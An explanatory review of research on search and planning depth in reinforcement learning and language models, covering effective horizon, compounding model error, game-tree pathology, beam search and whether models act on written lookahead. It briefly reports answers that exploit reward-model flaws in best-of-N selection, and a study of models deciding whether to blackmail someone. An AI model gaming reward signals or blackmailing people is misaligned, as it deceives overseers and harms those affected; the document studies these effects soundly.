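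In the example with actions A, B and C, one playout after each action returns totals of 5, 11 and 5. GORP picks B with k = 1 and m = 1, so the effective horizon is 1 + log₃(1) = 1. An agent without a value function needed two steps of lookahead to make the same choice. Evaluating actions by random play doesn't need the second step because, after B, the agent gets the reward of 10 whatever it does next.

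Now suppose the agent has ten actions at every step, the new ones earn nothing at the first step, and only one action after B earns the 10. Random playouts include that action one time in ten, so the agent values B at 2 on average, below the 5 it gives to A and C. More playouts only make the agent more confident in the wrong choice. If it tries all 100 two-step sequences once, it finds the total of 11 and takes B. The effective horizon is now 2, and this time the extra step is needed because the agent has to look further ahead.

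### Telling the need for lookahead from the difficulty of exploration

Laidlaw and colleagues describe the effective horizon, H, as roughly the number of lookahead steps a task requires when random play scores the leaves. The description is approximate because H combines two requirements. The depth k measures how far the agent has to search exhaustively, and the number of playouts m measures how much experience it needs to tell good actions from bad ones. Two cases from the paper show that either can be large while the other is small, though the paper does not compare the cases in this way.

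Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions at each step, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward, which is 1. Random play completes that sequence about once in 2^19 (roughly 524,000) attempts after the correct first action, and never after the wrong one. One step of lookahead therefore ranks the first actions correctly, but the agent has to play hundreds of thousands of times before it sees any difference between them. The effective horizon is about 20, almost all of it due to the difficulty of exploration.

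The second task adds a decoy. The wrong first action now gives a reward of 0.75 immediately and nothing afterwards. An agent that looks one step ahead with accurate averages values the correct action at about 0.000002, so it takes the decoy. Each further step of lookahead only doubles that value. At 19 steps it is 0.5, still less than 0.75, so the agent must search all 20 steps to choose correctly. The effective horizon is again about 20, but here the agent does need to look far ahead.

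Delayed reward alone does not create this need. In another of the paper's examples, each correct action earns a reward of 1, but the agent receives the total only at the end. A search that ignores rewards beyond its depth would have to reach the last step to find any. GORP needs only k = 1 because its random playouts run to the end, and the effective horizon stays small however long the task is.

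The effective horizon, H, could easily be misread as a planning depth. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions available, the researchers put H at no more than 10.2, but one step of lookahead is enough. The other 9.2 corresponds to about 25,000 playouts for each action.

### How well it matches observed results

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their measure with the results of PPO and DQN, two standard learning algorithms that act directly from a trained network without looking ahead. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of the 104 tasks where valuing actions by random play is enough, but in only 15 of the other 51.

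The effective horizon also predicted how much experience the algorithms needed. Across the tasks they solved, the rank correlation between predicted and observed amounts was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, compared with 0.69 and 0.58 for a measure that ignores all rewards beyond the planning window. However, the predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. For each algorithm, a cut-off on the predicted amount correctly classified 86% of tasks as solved or unsolved. Always guessing success would have been right on 61% of tasks for PPO and 75% for DQN. The researchers chose the best cut-off using the same tasks they scored it on.

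The pattern holds when the tasks include chance. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) modified the 155 tasks so that the previous action was repeated a quarter of the time. In more than half of them, an agent that estimated the value of actions through random play still earned at least 95% of the best possible return. Many of the others needed only two to five steps.

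The same paper introduces SQIRL, an algorithm that separates exploration from learning. It first gathers episodes in which the agent plays at random from some step onward. It then trains a neural network to predict the value of random play and improves those values with at most four backups. SQIRL solved 69 of the modified tasks, while PPO solved 96 and DQN 76. It succeeded in 85% of the tasks that both standard algorithms solved, and in none that both failed. The researchers tuned its depth and number of episodes separately for each task, and they present it more as a tool for understanding the other algorithms than as a competitor to them.

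This is good evidence that networks can learn most of these tasks without deep planning. It is weaker evidence about planning at test time, because GORP and SQIRL look ahead by trying actions in the real environment while they learn, and the policies they produce act with a planning depth of zero. Neither paper tests whether PPO or DQN would have done better with a search added after training, for example on the 60 deterministic tasks that PPO failed to solve.

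The choice of tasks also favours the learning view. To list every state, the researchers had to cut the tasks to between 10 and 200 steps and leave out any with more than 100 million states, which excludes Go and chess. In most of the Atari games, the agent acted only twice a second. In full-length Atari games, where no one could calculate the effective horizon, SQIRL performed about as well as PPO and DQN. GORP did about as well as them in deterministic versions of the games but poorly in the standard ones. Atari games, however, are not known for requiring long calculation.

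### Whether the benchmarks demand deep reasoning

Hamrick and colleagues raise the same objection to their own results. Only Acrobot and Go benefited strongly from search at test time, and they conclude that many popular environments may not fully test an agent's ability to reason. They include Sokoban, even though researchers often choose it because one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. If most benchmarks reward behavior that a network can learn in training, a median across benchmarks will make test-time search look unimportant. The median is weak evidence about how much search would help on a new task that resembles Go more than Hero.

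An average over a whole game can hide differences too, since search may matter in a few positions and be wasted in the rest. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) studied this using versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake in which the game keeps moving while the agent plans. They trained an AlphaZero-style planner, froze it, and then trained a small second network to decide before each search whether it should run for one, two, three or four frames, with 32 simulations per frame. During longer searches, the agent kept acting from its policy network.

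The learned budgets beat every fixed budget. The table compares them with the best fixed option in each game.

| Game | Best fixed budget | Score with it | Score with learned budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3 frames | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 3 frames | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 1 frame | 14.91 | 16.54 |

Every option averaged 32 simulations per frame, so the gain came from when the agent searched, not from how much computation it used. The gains were similar in Hex and Go with a limited clock, where scores with learned budgets averaged 0.58 in Hex and 0.59 in Go, compared with 0.43 and 0.51 for the best fixed budgets.

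In Tetris, the second network chose the shortest search almost only on nearly empty boards, where any sensible placement works, and chose longer searches on crowded ones. In Snake, it searched longer when the snake had few safe ways to continue. These choices fit the idea that extra search helps a lot in some positions and hardly at all in others. The Pac-Man results fit this idea less well. Muppidi and colleagues say in summary that the agent plans most when it is in danger, but in Pac-Man it chose the longest searches when the nearest ghost was far away and reacted quickly when one was close.

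The likely reason is that delay is dangerous when a ghost is near. The second network learned to weigh the benefit of a search against the harm of waiting, so it may choose a short search even when a longer one would find a better move. Waiting did not harm MuZero in the earlier study because its games paused while it searched. Muppidi and colleagues also gave their planner an exact simulator, which removed the model errors that may have hurt MuZero at 625 simulations. Their budgets count simulations, so the results do not isolate the effect of depth.

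## The case that deeper search can worsen decisions

The MuZero agents that Hamrick and colleagues trained had a lower median score with 625 simulations per move than with 50 or fewer, possibly because of errors in the learned world model. More search can also worsen a choice because it favours actions whose value the agent has overestimated, or because minimax magnifies errors as it passes values from the leaves to the root. Not all of these problems depend on depth, and fixing one may not fix the others.

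### Errors that build up along a simulated path

A learned world model predicts one step at a time, and each prediction becomes the input for the next. Suppose a model gets each step right 98% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. A simulated path is then right 90% of the time at five steps, 67% at twenty, and 36% at fifty. Researchers call this compounding error, and beyond some depth it means that most of the futures the agent compares will not happen.

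A model may be accurate in some states and inaccurate in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore sets the planning horizon separately for each state, using a learned estimate of how much error the model accumulates around that state. In the paper's experiments, the resulting agent learned policies more efficiently than the model-free and model-based agents it was compared with.

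*HaM-World* (2026) directly tests planning depth at decision time. Its planner controls simulated robots by drawing 128 candidate action sequences, simulating each one, and drawing new candidates near the best. It repeats this process for six rounds and normally looks six steps ahead. The researchers froze the trained agents and changed only the length of the sequences.

| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best return | Return at 20 steps |
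|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (swinging up a pole) | 58.9 | 63.6 at 12 steps | 61.7 |
| Cheetah (running) | 184.4 | 196.2 at 14 steps | 168.1 |
| Reacher (touching a target) | 150.6 | 150.6 at 6 steps | 126.0 |
| Finger (spinning an object) | 254.0 | 254.0 at 6 steps | 36.0 |

The model's prediction error grew at least sevenfold between 3 and 20 steps in all four tasks, which is consistent with compounding error. But it grew more in Cartpole than in Cheetah, and Cartpole was the only task where 20 steps beat 6. Longer plans have many more possible sequences, and the planner had the same number of candidates to cover them, so a sparser search may explain some of the losses. The agents had also trained with 6-step planning, which may have favoured that setting.

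### Why scarce data favours a short horizon

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, proved a bound that links the best horizon to the amount of data. Their agent observes every action in every state n times, estimates the transition probabilities, and follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. The agent's score uses a discount factor γ_eval, but the agent may plan with a lower one, γ. The researchers treat 1/(1−γ) as the planning horizon, which is ten steps for γ = 0.9 and a hundred for γ = 0.99.

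With probability at least 1−δ, the agent's loss compared with the optimal policy satisfies

loss ≤ R·(γ_eval − γ) / ((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + (2R/(1−γ)²) · √( ln(2·S·A·P/δ) / 2n )

R is the largest possible reward, S is the number of states, and A is the number of actions. P is the number of policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities, given the rewards and γ.

The term before the plus sign is the loss from planning too short-sightedly, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The term after it is the loss from planning with an estimated model, and it grows with γ. If h is the planning horizon, h_eval is the horizon that γ_eval implies, and c is the square root, the bound becomes R·(h_eval − h + 2h²c). As h increases, the first loss falls linearly while the second grows with h². If c did not depend on h, the total would be smallest at h = 1/(4c). Since c is proportional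 to 1/√n, four times as much data would then double the best horizon.

P, the number of policies that can be optimal, grows with the planning horizon, which strengthens the case for planning less far ahead. When the discount factor γ is 0, the agent takes the highest immediate reward, so only one policy can be optimal (barring ties). As γ approaches 1, almost any policy can be optimal. An agent with more policies to choose from is more likely to find one that looks good only because of quirks in a small sample. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a statistical model fits the noise in its data.

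The bound is very loose. For a task with ten states and two actions, with δ at 5% and P at its maximum, it favours a ten-step horizon only when the agent has seen each action in each state about 11,000 times. The researchers' experiments show the same pattern with far less data. They generated 1,000 random tasks of that size and gave agents between 5 and 50 trajectories of ten steps each. The best γ rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps. The agents were scored with γ_eval at 0.99, a horizon of about a hundred steps.

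In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues varied depth directly by limiting the length of simulated paths in Monte Carlo tree search with UCT on RockSample, a standard planning problem. They ran 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per decision. An intermediate depth earned the most reward at all three settings, and the best depth rose with the number of simulations. A deeper tree spreads the same simulations over more branches, so the agent's estimate of each branch is less reliable. Compounding error cannot explain the result, because the search had an accurate simulator.

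### Taking the highest of many noisy estimates

A search compares estimates and keeps the highest. If the estimates contain random errors, the highest is likely to be an overestimate. Suppose ten actions are equally good and each estimate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by 1.54 on average. With 100 actions, it exceeds the true value by 2.51 on average. A full search with ten actions per step has 10 leaves at depth one and 100 at depth two, so searching deeper can increase this overestimation unless discounting or more accurate leaf values offset it.

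Overestimation can worsen a choice when it raises the scores of some actions more than others. If all scores rise by the same amount, their order stays the same, and in the example any choice is as good as another. But suppose action A certainly earns 1, while action B leads to 100 possible next actions that are all worth 0. If the estimates after B have the same noise as before, an agent using two-step lookahead values B at about 2.5 and usually takes it. An agent that relies on a single noisy estimate of B takes A 84% of the time.

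### When minimax magnifies errors

Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that deeper minimax search can make a program judge positions less accurately, an effect known as game-tree pathology. It arises when neighbouring positions have only weakly related values, the evaluation function's errors are independent, and those errors do not become rarer deeper in the tree. Having more possible moves makes it more likely, as does having few distinct values, such as only "won" and "lost".

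In a simple game, every position has two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. If 61.8% of the positions at one level are won, and their values are independent, the same share is won at every level. A program that searches this game mistakes a lost position for a won one if it misjudges either of the two positions below it, and mistakes spread upwards faster than they cancel out. If the program misjudges a random 1% of the positions where its search stops, it misjudges the current position 1.5% of the time when it looks two moves ahead, 3.4% at six moves and 7.5% at ten.

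Most real games do not meet these conditions. A chess player who is a queen ahead is usually still ahead after any sensible move, so neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. In the example, if the two positions after a move always had the same value, the program would miss a win only if it evaluated both incorrectly. Looking two moves ahead would then cut the error rate from 1% to about 0.03%. Evaluation also tends to get easier near the end of a game, and a search that reaches the end returns the exact result. Even with independent values, deeper search helps if the evaluation error falls by more than about 19% with each level.

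### Search with an accurate model

In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) tested whether poor predictions explain why search often gives disappointing results. They compared two agents that control simulated robots and have similar networks and training objectives. TD-MPC2 chooses its actions by search. MR.Q chooses them directly with a policy network, and learns to predict the next state only to build useful internal representations. The researchers added TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2. The search looked three steps ahead and used a value function to estimate the rewards after that.

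Search lowered MR.Q's score in 16 of 17 tasks and raised TD-MPC2's in 12. MR.Q had the more accurate world model in 13 of the 17, so model error does not explain the difference. In a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up, search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points out of a possible 1,000.

The researchers trace the harm to the value function. During training, search chooses the actions that go into the data, but the learning rule values each next state by the action that the policy network would take there, because running a search for every training example would take too much compute. The agent therefore learns values for actions that rarely appear in its data, and nothing corrects the ones it overrates. Adding search made MR.Q overestimate its future reward in nearly every task. The only task where search helped was the one with the least overestimation.

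Their remedy, MRS.Q, trains ten value functions and uses their lowest estimate, both in training and when scoring simulated paths. An action then gets a high value only if all ten functions rate it highly, and all ten are less likely to give a high rating in error. In the table, Gym scores are relative to an older algorithm and the others are in thousands of points.

| Benchmark | MR.Q without search | MR.Q with search | MRS.Q |
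|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, no hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q also differs from MR.Q in a few minor settings, but the number of value functions matters by itself. With two instead of ten, MRS.Q scored 0.63 lower on Gym and 0.40 lower on HumanoidBench with hands. Even with ten, search did not help on every benchmark, since MR.Q without search scored slightly higher on the DeepMind tasks.

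This is strong evidence that search can do harm even when the model predicts well. Every search looked three steps ahead, so the results do not show the effect of depth. They also do not show what would happen if an evaluator added search to a finished agent, because these agents searched while they gathered training data.

Chang and colleagues discuss depth in a constructed example where both the world model and the value function are perfect. The agent must choose the same one of ten actions at every step, and any other action ends its chance of a reward. A search that simulates 1,000 random sequences finds a successful one 63% of the time at a depth of three, but only about once in ten million searches at a depth of ten. Looking one step ahead at all ten actions would find the right one, so the failure comes from an incomplete search.

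Unreliable value estimates may also explain why performance collapsed when Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search. Breadth-first search examines even the actions that the learned policy rates as poor, so it reaches many states that the agent rarely met in training. The collapse is not evidence that depth is harmful, because breadth-first search is much shallower than MuZero's usual search for the same number of simulations.

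### Wider beam search in language models

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument about overestimation to language models that solve problems step by step. In the paper's beam search, the model writes k possible next steps for each of k partial solutions. A scorer rates all n = k² candidates, and the search keeps the k with the highest scores.

To estimate how wide the beam should be, they assume that exactly one candidate is correct and that its true quality is higher than that of the others by Δ. The scorer adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ. The best of the n−1 wrong candidates then scores about σ·√(2 ln(n−1)) above its true quality. This excess equals Δ when the number of candidates reaches

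n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The largest useful beam width is the square root of n̂, rounded down. When Δ equals σ, this width is 1, which means no search. It rises to 2 when Δ is twice σ and to 9 when Δ is three times σ, so a somewhat better scorer can support a much wider search.

The formula is cautious, partly because the approximation overstates the excess for small n. With 15 wrong candidates it gives 2.33σ, while the exact average is 1.74σ. More fundamentally, the formula finds where the best wrong candidate is expected to score as high as the correct one, but search can still be better than no search beyond that point. Under the same assumptions, a random candidate is correct one time in n, and the highest-scoring candidate is correct more often than that, however large n is. If a wider beam does worse than a single sample, the scorer's errors probably favour wrong answers systematically.

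The researchers tested beam widths from one to four on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. They used two scorers, perplexity and a process reward model. Perplexity measures how well the language model predicts its own text, while a process reward model is a separate network trained to judge whether each step is correct.

| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Reward model, width 1 | Reward model, width 4 |
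|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The contrast supports the claim that the quality of the scorer determines whether a wider search helps. It supports the formula less strongly, because the researchers did not measure Δ or σ and inferred the useful widths from the same results. The losses under perplexity are also uncertain, with standard errors at width four of 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. With the reward model, all three language models performed best at width four, the widest setting tested, so the study did not find a width at which search guided by the reward model starts to worsen results.

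Dalal and colleagues also looked at individual choices. In a biology test scored by perplexity, the beam dropped a correct solution because a wrong one scored 0.009 higher. The top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of the selections in that subject. They suggest checking these margins, and comparing beam widths of one and two on a small set of questions, before running a wider search. All of their tests kept the same limit of 24 reasoning steps, so they concern breadth, not planning depth.

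### Best-of-N selection and reward over-optimisation

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N complete answers and a scorer picks one. Dalal and colleagues treat this as beam search with a depth of one because the whole answer counts as a single step, although it is sampling rather than lookahead. They cite 2023 experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton that used an imperfect reward model as the scorer. Beyond a certain N, the selected answers became worse by the true measure of quality, an effect researchers call reward over-optimisation.

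Best-of-N selection involves no planning, but it can still produce worse answers when N is large. If one answer in a hundred exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets the highest possible score despite being useless, the chance of selecting such an answer is 1 − 0.99^N. That is 1% for a single answer, 10% for ten answers and 63% for a hundred. Quality improves at first because selection mostly removes ordinary mistakes, then falls as selection mostly picks answers that exploit the flaw.

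### Predicted improvement without better execution

A planner can have the same problem when it works on one plan for too long. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a planner that uses a fixed world model to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. The planner starts with random action sequences and adjusts them in up to 90 rounds, each time bringing the predicted end point closer to the goal. The researchers carried out plans from 720 saved states to see where the robot actually ended up.

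The actual error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten rounds. It was 22.8 after 30 rounds and 23.4 after 90. The later rounds kept lowering the predicted error without improving the plan, and the gap between predicted and actual error grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

Liu and colleagues then had the model rank eight plans at each of 300 states. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.41 with the true one when the plans were action sequences recorded in the training data, but −0.03 when they came from eight separate runs of the planner. Part of this drop may arise because the optimised plans differ less from one another than the recorded ones, which makes them harder to rank.

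The researchers' alternative, CriticJEPA, uses a trained network to propose plans, adjusts them for only a few rounds, and uses the world model to choose among them. With five rounds of adjustment, it raised success in the maze from 67.6% to 89.1% and used about a twenty-sixth of the computation. Much of that gain comes from better proposals. In a test that changed only the number of rounds, success was 84.0% with none, 94.7% with two and 90.7% with twenty. The drop between two and twenty rounds is six episodes out of 150, which is weak evidence that extra rounds reduced success. The number of rounds is also separate from planning depth, because the planner can adjust a plan many times without making it longer.

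### Why the bound in favour of depth still holds

The classical bound on an agent's loss, 2γ^h·ε/(1−γ), falls as search depth h increases, but it applies only when the model is exact and the search is complete. It therefore does not cover *HaM-World*, which uses a learned model, or Chang and colleagues' constructed example, which uses an incomplete random search. In a game without discounting, γ is 1, so the bound guarantees no benefit from depth and does not conflict with game-tree pathology. Even where the bound applies, an agent's actual loss can rise with depth while the bound falls.

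With an exact model and enough computation, the main reason to plan less deeply is to save time. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of a task's rewards and transitions that limit how much an agent loses by planning less deeply. With a learned model, deeper search makes the agent rely less on its value function and more on its world model. An intermediate depth is often best, and the best depth tends to increase with a better world model and decrease with a better value function.

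### Reading a curve that rises and then falls

When an evaluator tests a system at several depths and its score rises and then falls, the peak may be partly luck, because it is the highest of several noisy estimates. If five depths are equally good, the highest score will exceed their true level by about 1.16 standard errors on average. The evaluator can check for this by testing the best-scoring depth and a greater one on new tasks.

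If the fall is real, it shows that extra depth harmed this system with this search budget, but finding the cause takes further experiments. If the peak moves to a greater depth when the search runs more simulations, as it did in RockSample, the original search had too few simulations for the extra depth. If the fall disappears when an exact simulator replaces the learned model, the model's prediction errors caused it. If it disappears when the search scores leaves by their true outcomes, errors in the value function caused it.

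The depth at which performance peaks does not show how far ahead the task requires a system to look. In the Finger task, HaM-World did best at six steps, but a planner with a better model or more candidates might do better at twelve. Even if performance is still rising at the greatest depth tested, it could fall at greater depths.

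## Whether language models act on the lookahead they write

A tree-search program chooses its action by a rule that uses the steps it simulates. A language model that writes out a search in its reasoning trace follows no such rule and may choose its move on other grounds. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* by turning reasoning traces into search trees, checking which parts of each tree predicted the model's move, and deleting parts of the traces to see whether the move changed. They conclude that models write deep lookahead but choose almost entirely by how the board looks after their own next move.

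### From traces to trees

The researchers used the four-in-a-row game in which van Opheusden and colleagues had studied people. The game is probably rarer in training data than chess or Go, so models are less likely to have memorised good moves. The tournament had 27 entrants, with a few models entered at two effort settings, and every pair played four games. The analysis covers only the 14 entrants with complete reasoning traces, among them versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, because the developers of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and most other proprietary models release only summaries of their models' reasoning. These 14 produced 9,696 traces in 1,092 games.

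A GPT-5 judge listed every move explicitly considered in each trace. Suppose a trace includes a possible move at (2,4), an expected reply at either (1,3) or (2,2), and an alternative first move at (0,3). The resulting tree has two first moves, one of them with two replies, so its breadth and depth are both two.

To check the judge, a person transcribed 140 traces into trees by hand. Chen and colleagues compared these with the judge's trees using a similarity measure from *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that extracted trees from reasoning about mathematics. The measure counts the nodes that must be added or deleted to turn one tree into the other, divides by the size of the larger tree, and subtracts the result from 1. The average similarity was 0.956. The judge got the greatest depth right in 98.6% of traces, the breadth in 87.9% and the whole tree in 75.0%.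 It missed more nodes at deeper levels but also added more false ones there, so it did not make the trees systematically too shallow.

### Depth, breadth and winning

The deepest line in each trace averaged 1.78 moves, and the averages for individual entrants ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that people look four to six moves ahead, but they inferred this from play, while this count covers only moves named in the text, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A language model may also look ahead in its activations without writing any of it down.

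Entrants that wrote larger trees won more games. Their trees tended to be both deeper and broader, so Chen and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of depth and breadth. Win rate rose with breadth (β = 0.075, p = 0.0025) but not with depth (β = −0.015, p = 0.82). This is only weak evidence that depth doesn't help, because with 14 entrants, a p-value of 0.82 implies a 95% interval for the depth coefficient from about −0.16 to 0.13. The entrants also differed in training and size, and either could affect both how broadly a model searches and how well it plays.

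GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, offers a cleaner comparison because it played at both medium and high reasoning effort with the same weights. At high effort it wrote larger trees and won more often, so more deliberation improved its play. But the effort setting changes the whole trace, including how many moves the model considers and how often it checks them, so the result does not show that greater depth was the cause.

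### Four accounts of how a model picks its move

Chen and colleagues next asked how the trees relate to the moves. They scored board positions with a heuristic function h, which adds up a player's useful patterns, such as two or three pieces in an open line, and subtracts the opponent's. They compared four decision models that use this function in different ways.

- The no-tree model ignores the trace and scores every legal move by the position it leads to.
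- The myopic model does the same, but only for the first moves that appear in the tree.
- The full-tree model scores the leaves and carries the values back to the first moves by minimax.
- The discount model mixes the score of each position with the value carried back from the positions below it.

The discount model's rule for a position s that has written continuations is

V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·V(best continuation)

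The best continuation has the highest value on the language model's turn and the lowest value on the opponent's turn. At a leaf, V(s) = h(s). Here γ is the weight on deeper nodes, not a discount on later rewards. Setting γ = 0 gives the myopic model, and setting γ = 1 gives the full-tree model.

Suppose move X leads to a position that scores 4, but a reply written in the trace lowers the score to −3. Move Y leads to a position that scores 1, and the reply leaves it at 1. The discount model values X at 4 − 7γ and Y at 1, so it ranks X higher whenever γ is below about 0.43. A player that acts on the written reply chooses Y. If a γ near zero best fits a language model's moves over hundreds of positions, the language model is choosing as though it had not written the replies.

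The researchers fitted all four decision models to the moves of 13 entrants, after dropping Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct because it produced fewer than 20 usable trees. The myopic model fitted better than the full-tree model for all 13. On turns where only one of the two predicted the move correctly, the myopic model was right 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every entrant. The myopic model also beat the no-tree model, so knowing which first moves a language model had considered did help to predict its choice.

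An unreliable fitting method could have produced this pattern, so Chen and colleagues simulated players that used each rule and fitted the models to their moves. The method identified the right rule for 12 of the 13 entrants. When they repeated the analysis with a more general set of board features, the myopic model still beat the full-tree model for all 13, and γ was zero for ten. It was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. Chen and colleagues describe these values as small, but at 0.44 the deeper nodes carry nearly half the weight. For these three entrants, the claim that deep nodes have no weight depends on which features are used to score the board.

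Caution is also warranted because the heuristic function counts open threats, so the myopic model already gives a lower score to a position where the opponent has three in a row and can win next turn. A player can avoid that position by recognising the pattern, without simulating the opponent's reply. The entrants that gave more weight to their opponents' threats won more games.

The full-tree model may also fit badly for reasons unrelated to myopia. It treats the replies named in a trace as the only ones possible, and it compares candidate moves that were explored to different depths. Also, if the language model remarks in a trace that the opponent needs three particular squares to complete a column, the judge is instructed to list all three as replies, although the language model may only have noticed a threat. A language model that used its lookahead selectively, say by rejecting any move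 with an obvious refutation, could therefore look myopic in this comparison.

### Deleting parts of the trace

The pruning experiment tests causation more directly. In traces from three models, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every paragraph with its role, its candidate move, and the moves simulated at each depth. On 150 paragraphs that a person had also labelled, it found 98.2% of the simulated moves and gave 97.2% of those the same depth as the person did.

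The researchers deleted chosen paragraphs from the model's reasoning trace, gave the shortened trace back to the model as its own reasoning, and had it name a move without further thinking. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, because the model could otherwise copy the decision. That deletion alone changed at most 2.1% of moves. The table shows how often the move changed when they deleted more.

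| Also deleted | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that simulate only first moves | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that simulate only opponent replies | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Everything about the rejected move with the largest branch | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The trace clearly affects which move the models choose, because deleting the discussion of the chosen move changed at least 32% of each model's decisions. The models still named the same move in 40% to 68% of cases, which suggests that the board and the remaining text were often enough to determine the choice. Restoring the first-move paragraphs brought the change rate below 5%, and restoring deeper text lowered it by at most another 2.1 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallow assessment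 of each candidate move drives the choice.

### What the pruning test can and cannot establish

The small effect of the deeper text is less informative than it looks, because the researchers restored only paragraphs whose simulated moves were all opponent replies. A paragraph such as "If I play (2,4), they must block at (1,3), and then I win at (2,6)" covers three depths, so it stayed deleted throughout. The row in which only first-move paragraphs remain is better evidence. With all the longer lines about the chosen move deleted, the model still makes the same choice more than 95% of the time.

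That result has another possible explanation. The experiment keeps a paragraph like "So (2,4) looks strong", which simulates only a first move. But the model may have written that verdict because of the three-move line just before it, and deleting the line afterward doesn't remove its influence. The experiment therefore shows that a model can name its move without rereading its lookahead, but it doesn't rule out that the lookahead helped form the verdict.

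Redundancy is a related problem. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering or deleting a single reasoning step revealed little. The researchers attribute this to models recovering the right answer from the other steps. Chen and colleagues deleted much more than one step, but if a trace assesses the same move several times, what remains could still contain the conclusion.

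In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into the reasoning traces of models deciding whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences, and sentences copied from other traces, barely changed the decisions. Sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects when the model itself had generated them at that point. The researchers suggest that models often ignore or correct text that does not fit their train of thought, which is a concern for experiments that edit reasoning. To delete a sentence, they cut the trace before it, let the model continue, and repeated this until the idea no longer returned. Sentences that set out a plan were hard to remove this way, but removing them had large effects.

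The same method would work for four-in-a-row. A researcher could cut each trace just before the first deep line, generate many continuations, and keep those in which the model never looks beyond its own move. Since the model would write a new verdict each time, the comparison would capture any effect of lookahead on the verdict.

Some evidence from other tasks supports Chen and colleagues' reading. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated a model's answer after each step of its reasoning. The answer typically settled in one sharp transition well before the end of the trace, and later steps didn't change its probability. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. If a model playing four-in-a-row settles on a move when it first assesses that move, the deeper lines it writes afterward don't affect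 its choice. Measuring the probability of the final move after every paragraph would show whether this happens.

### Whether ignoring deep lines is a mistake

Chen and colleagues measured how often pruning changed the chosen move, but not whether the new move was weaker. A position may offer several good moves, so their results describe how models choose without showing how much strength they lose by choosing that way.

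Ignoring deep lines may be sensible. A model has to track the board from a compact line of letters and digits, and it could misplace a piece with each move it simulates. If its picture of the board three moves ahead is often wrong, a choice based on the next position may be safer, for the same reason that a planner with an inaccurate world model does better with a short horizon. Chen and colleagues offer this as one of three explanations. The others are that the network cannot reliably pass values back through a long text, and that it has learned rules of thumb that differ from minimax. A test could separate the first explanation from the other two by checking each simulated board for errors and measuring whether models give more weight to the lines they simulated correctly.

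The contrast with people also needs qualifying. Chen and colleagues describe human expertise as resting mainly on deeper search, but in van Opheusden and colleagues' laboratory study, players improved more by overlooking fewer patterns than by searching deeper. The findings on models come from a single game and from models available in 2025, and the analysis of traces left out most of the proprietary systems.

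### Chess models trained on lookahead

The clearest contrary case is a chess model that Schultz and colleagues trained to write out search trees, which played better as its trees grew. Its training examples were minimax trees scored with Stockfish, a strong chess engine, and each ended with the move that the tree supported. The model thus learned to base its move on its lookahead, which general-purpose models may never have been trained to do. It could also track the board reliably, since the network it was built from correctly predicted the position after a move in at least 99.6% of cases, even on random positions that would never arise in a real game.

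This suggests that a language model can act on written lookahead if it tracks the board well and has been trained to pass values back up the tree. The result does not isolate the effect of depth, and the researchers tested trees at most two moves deep. They measured playing strength, which does not show whether the model would have made the same moves with the deeper lines deleted.

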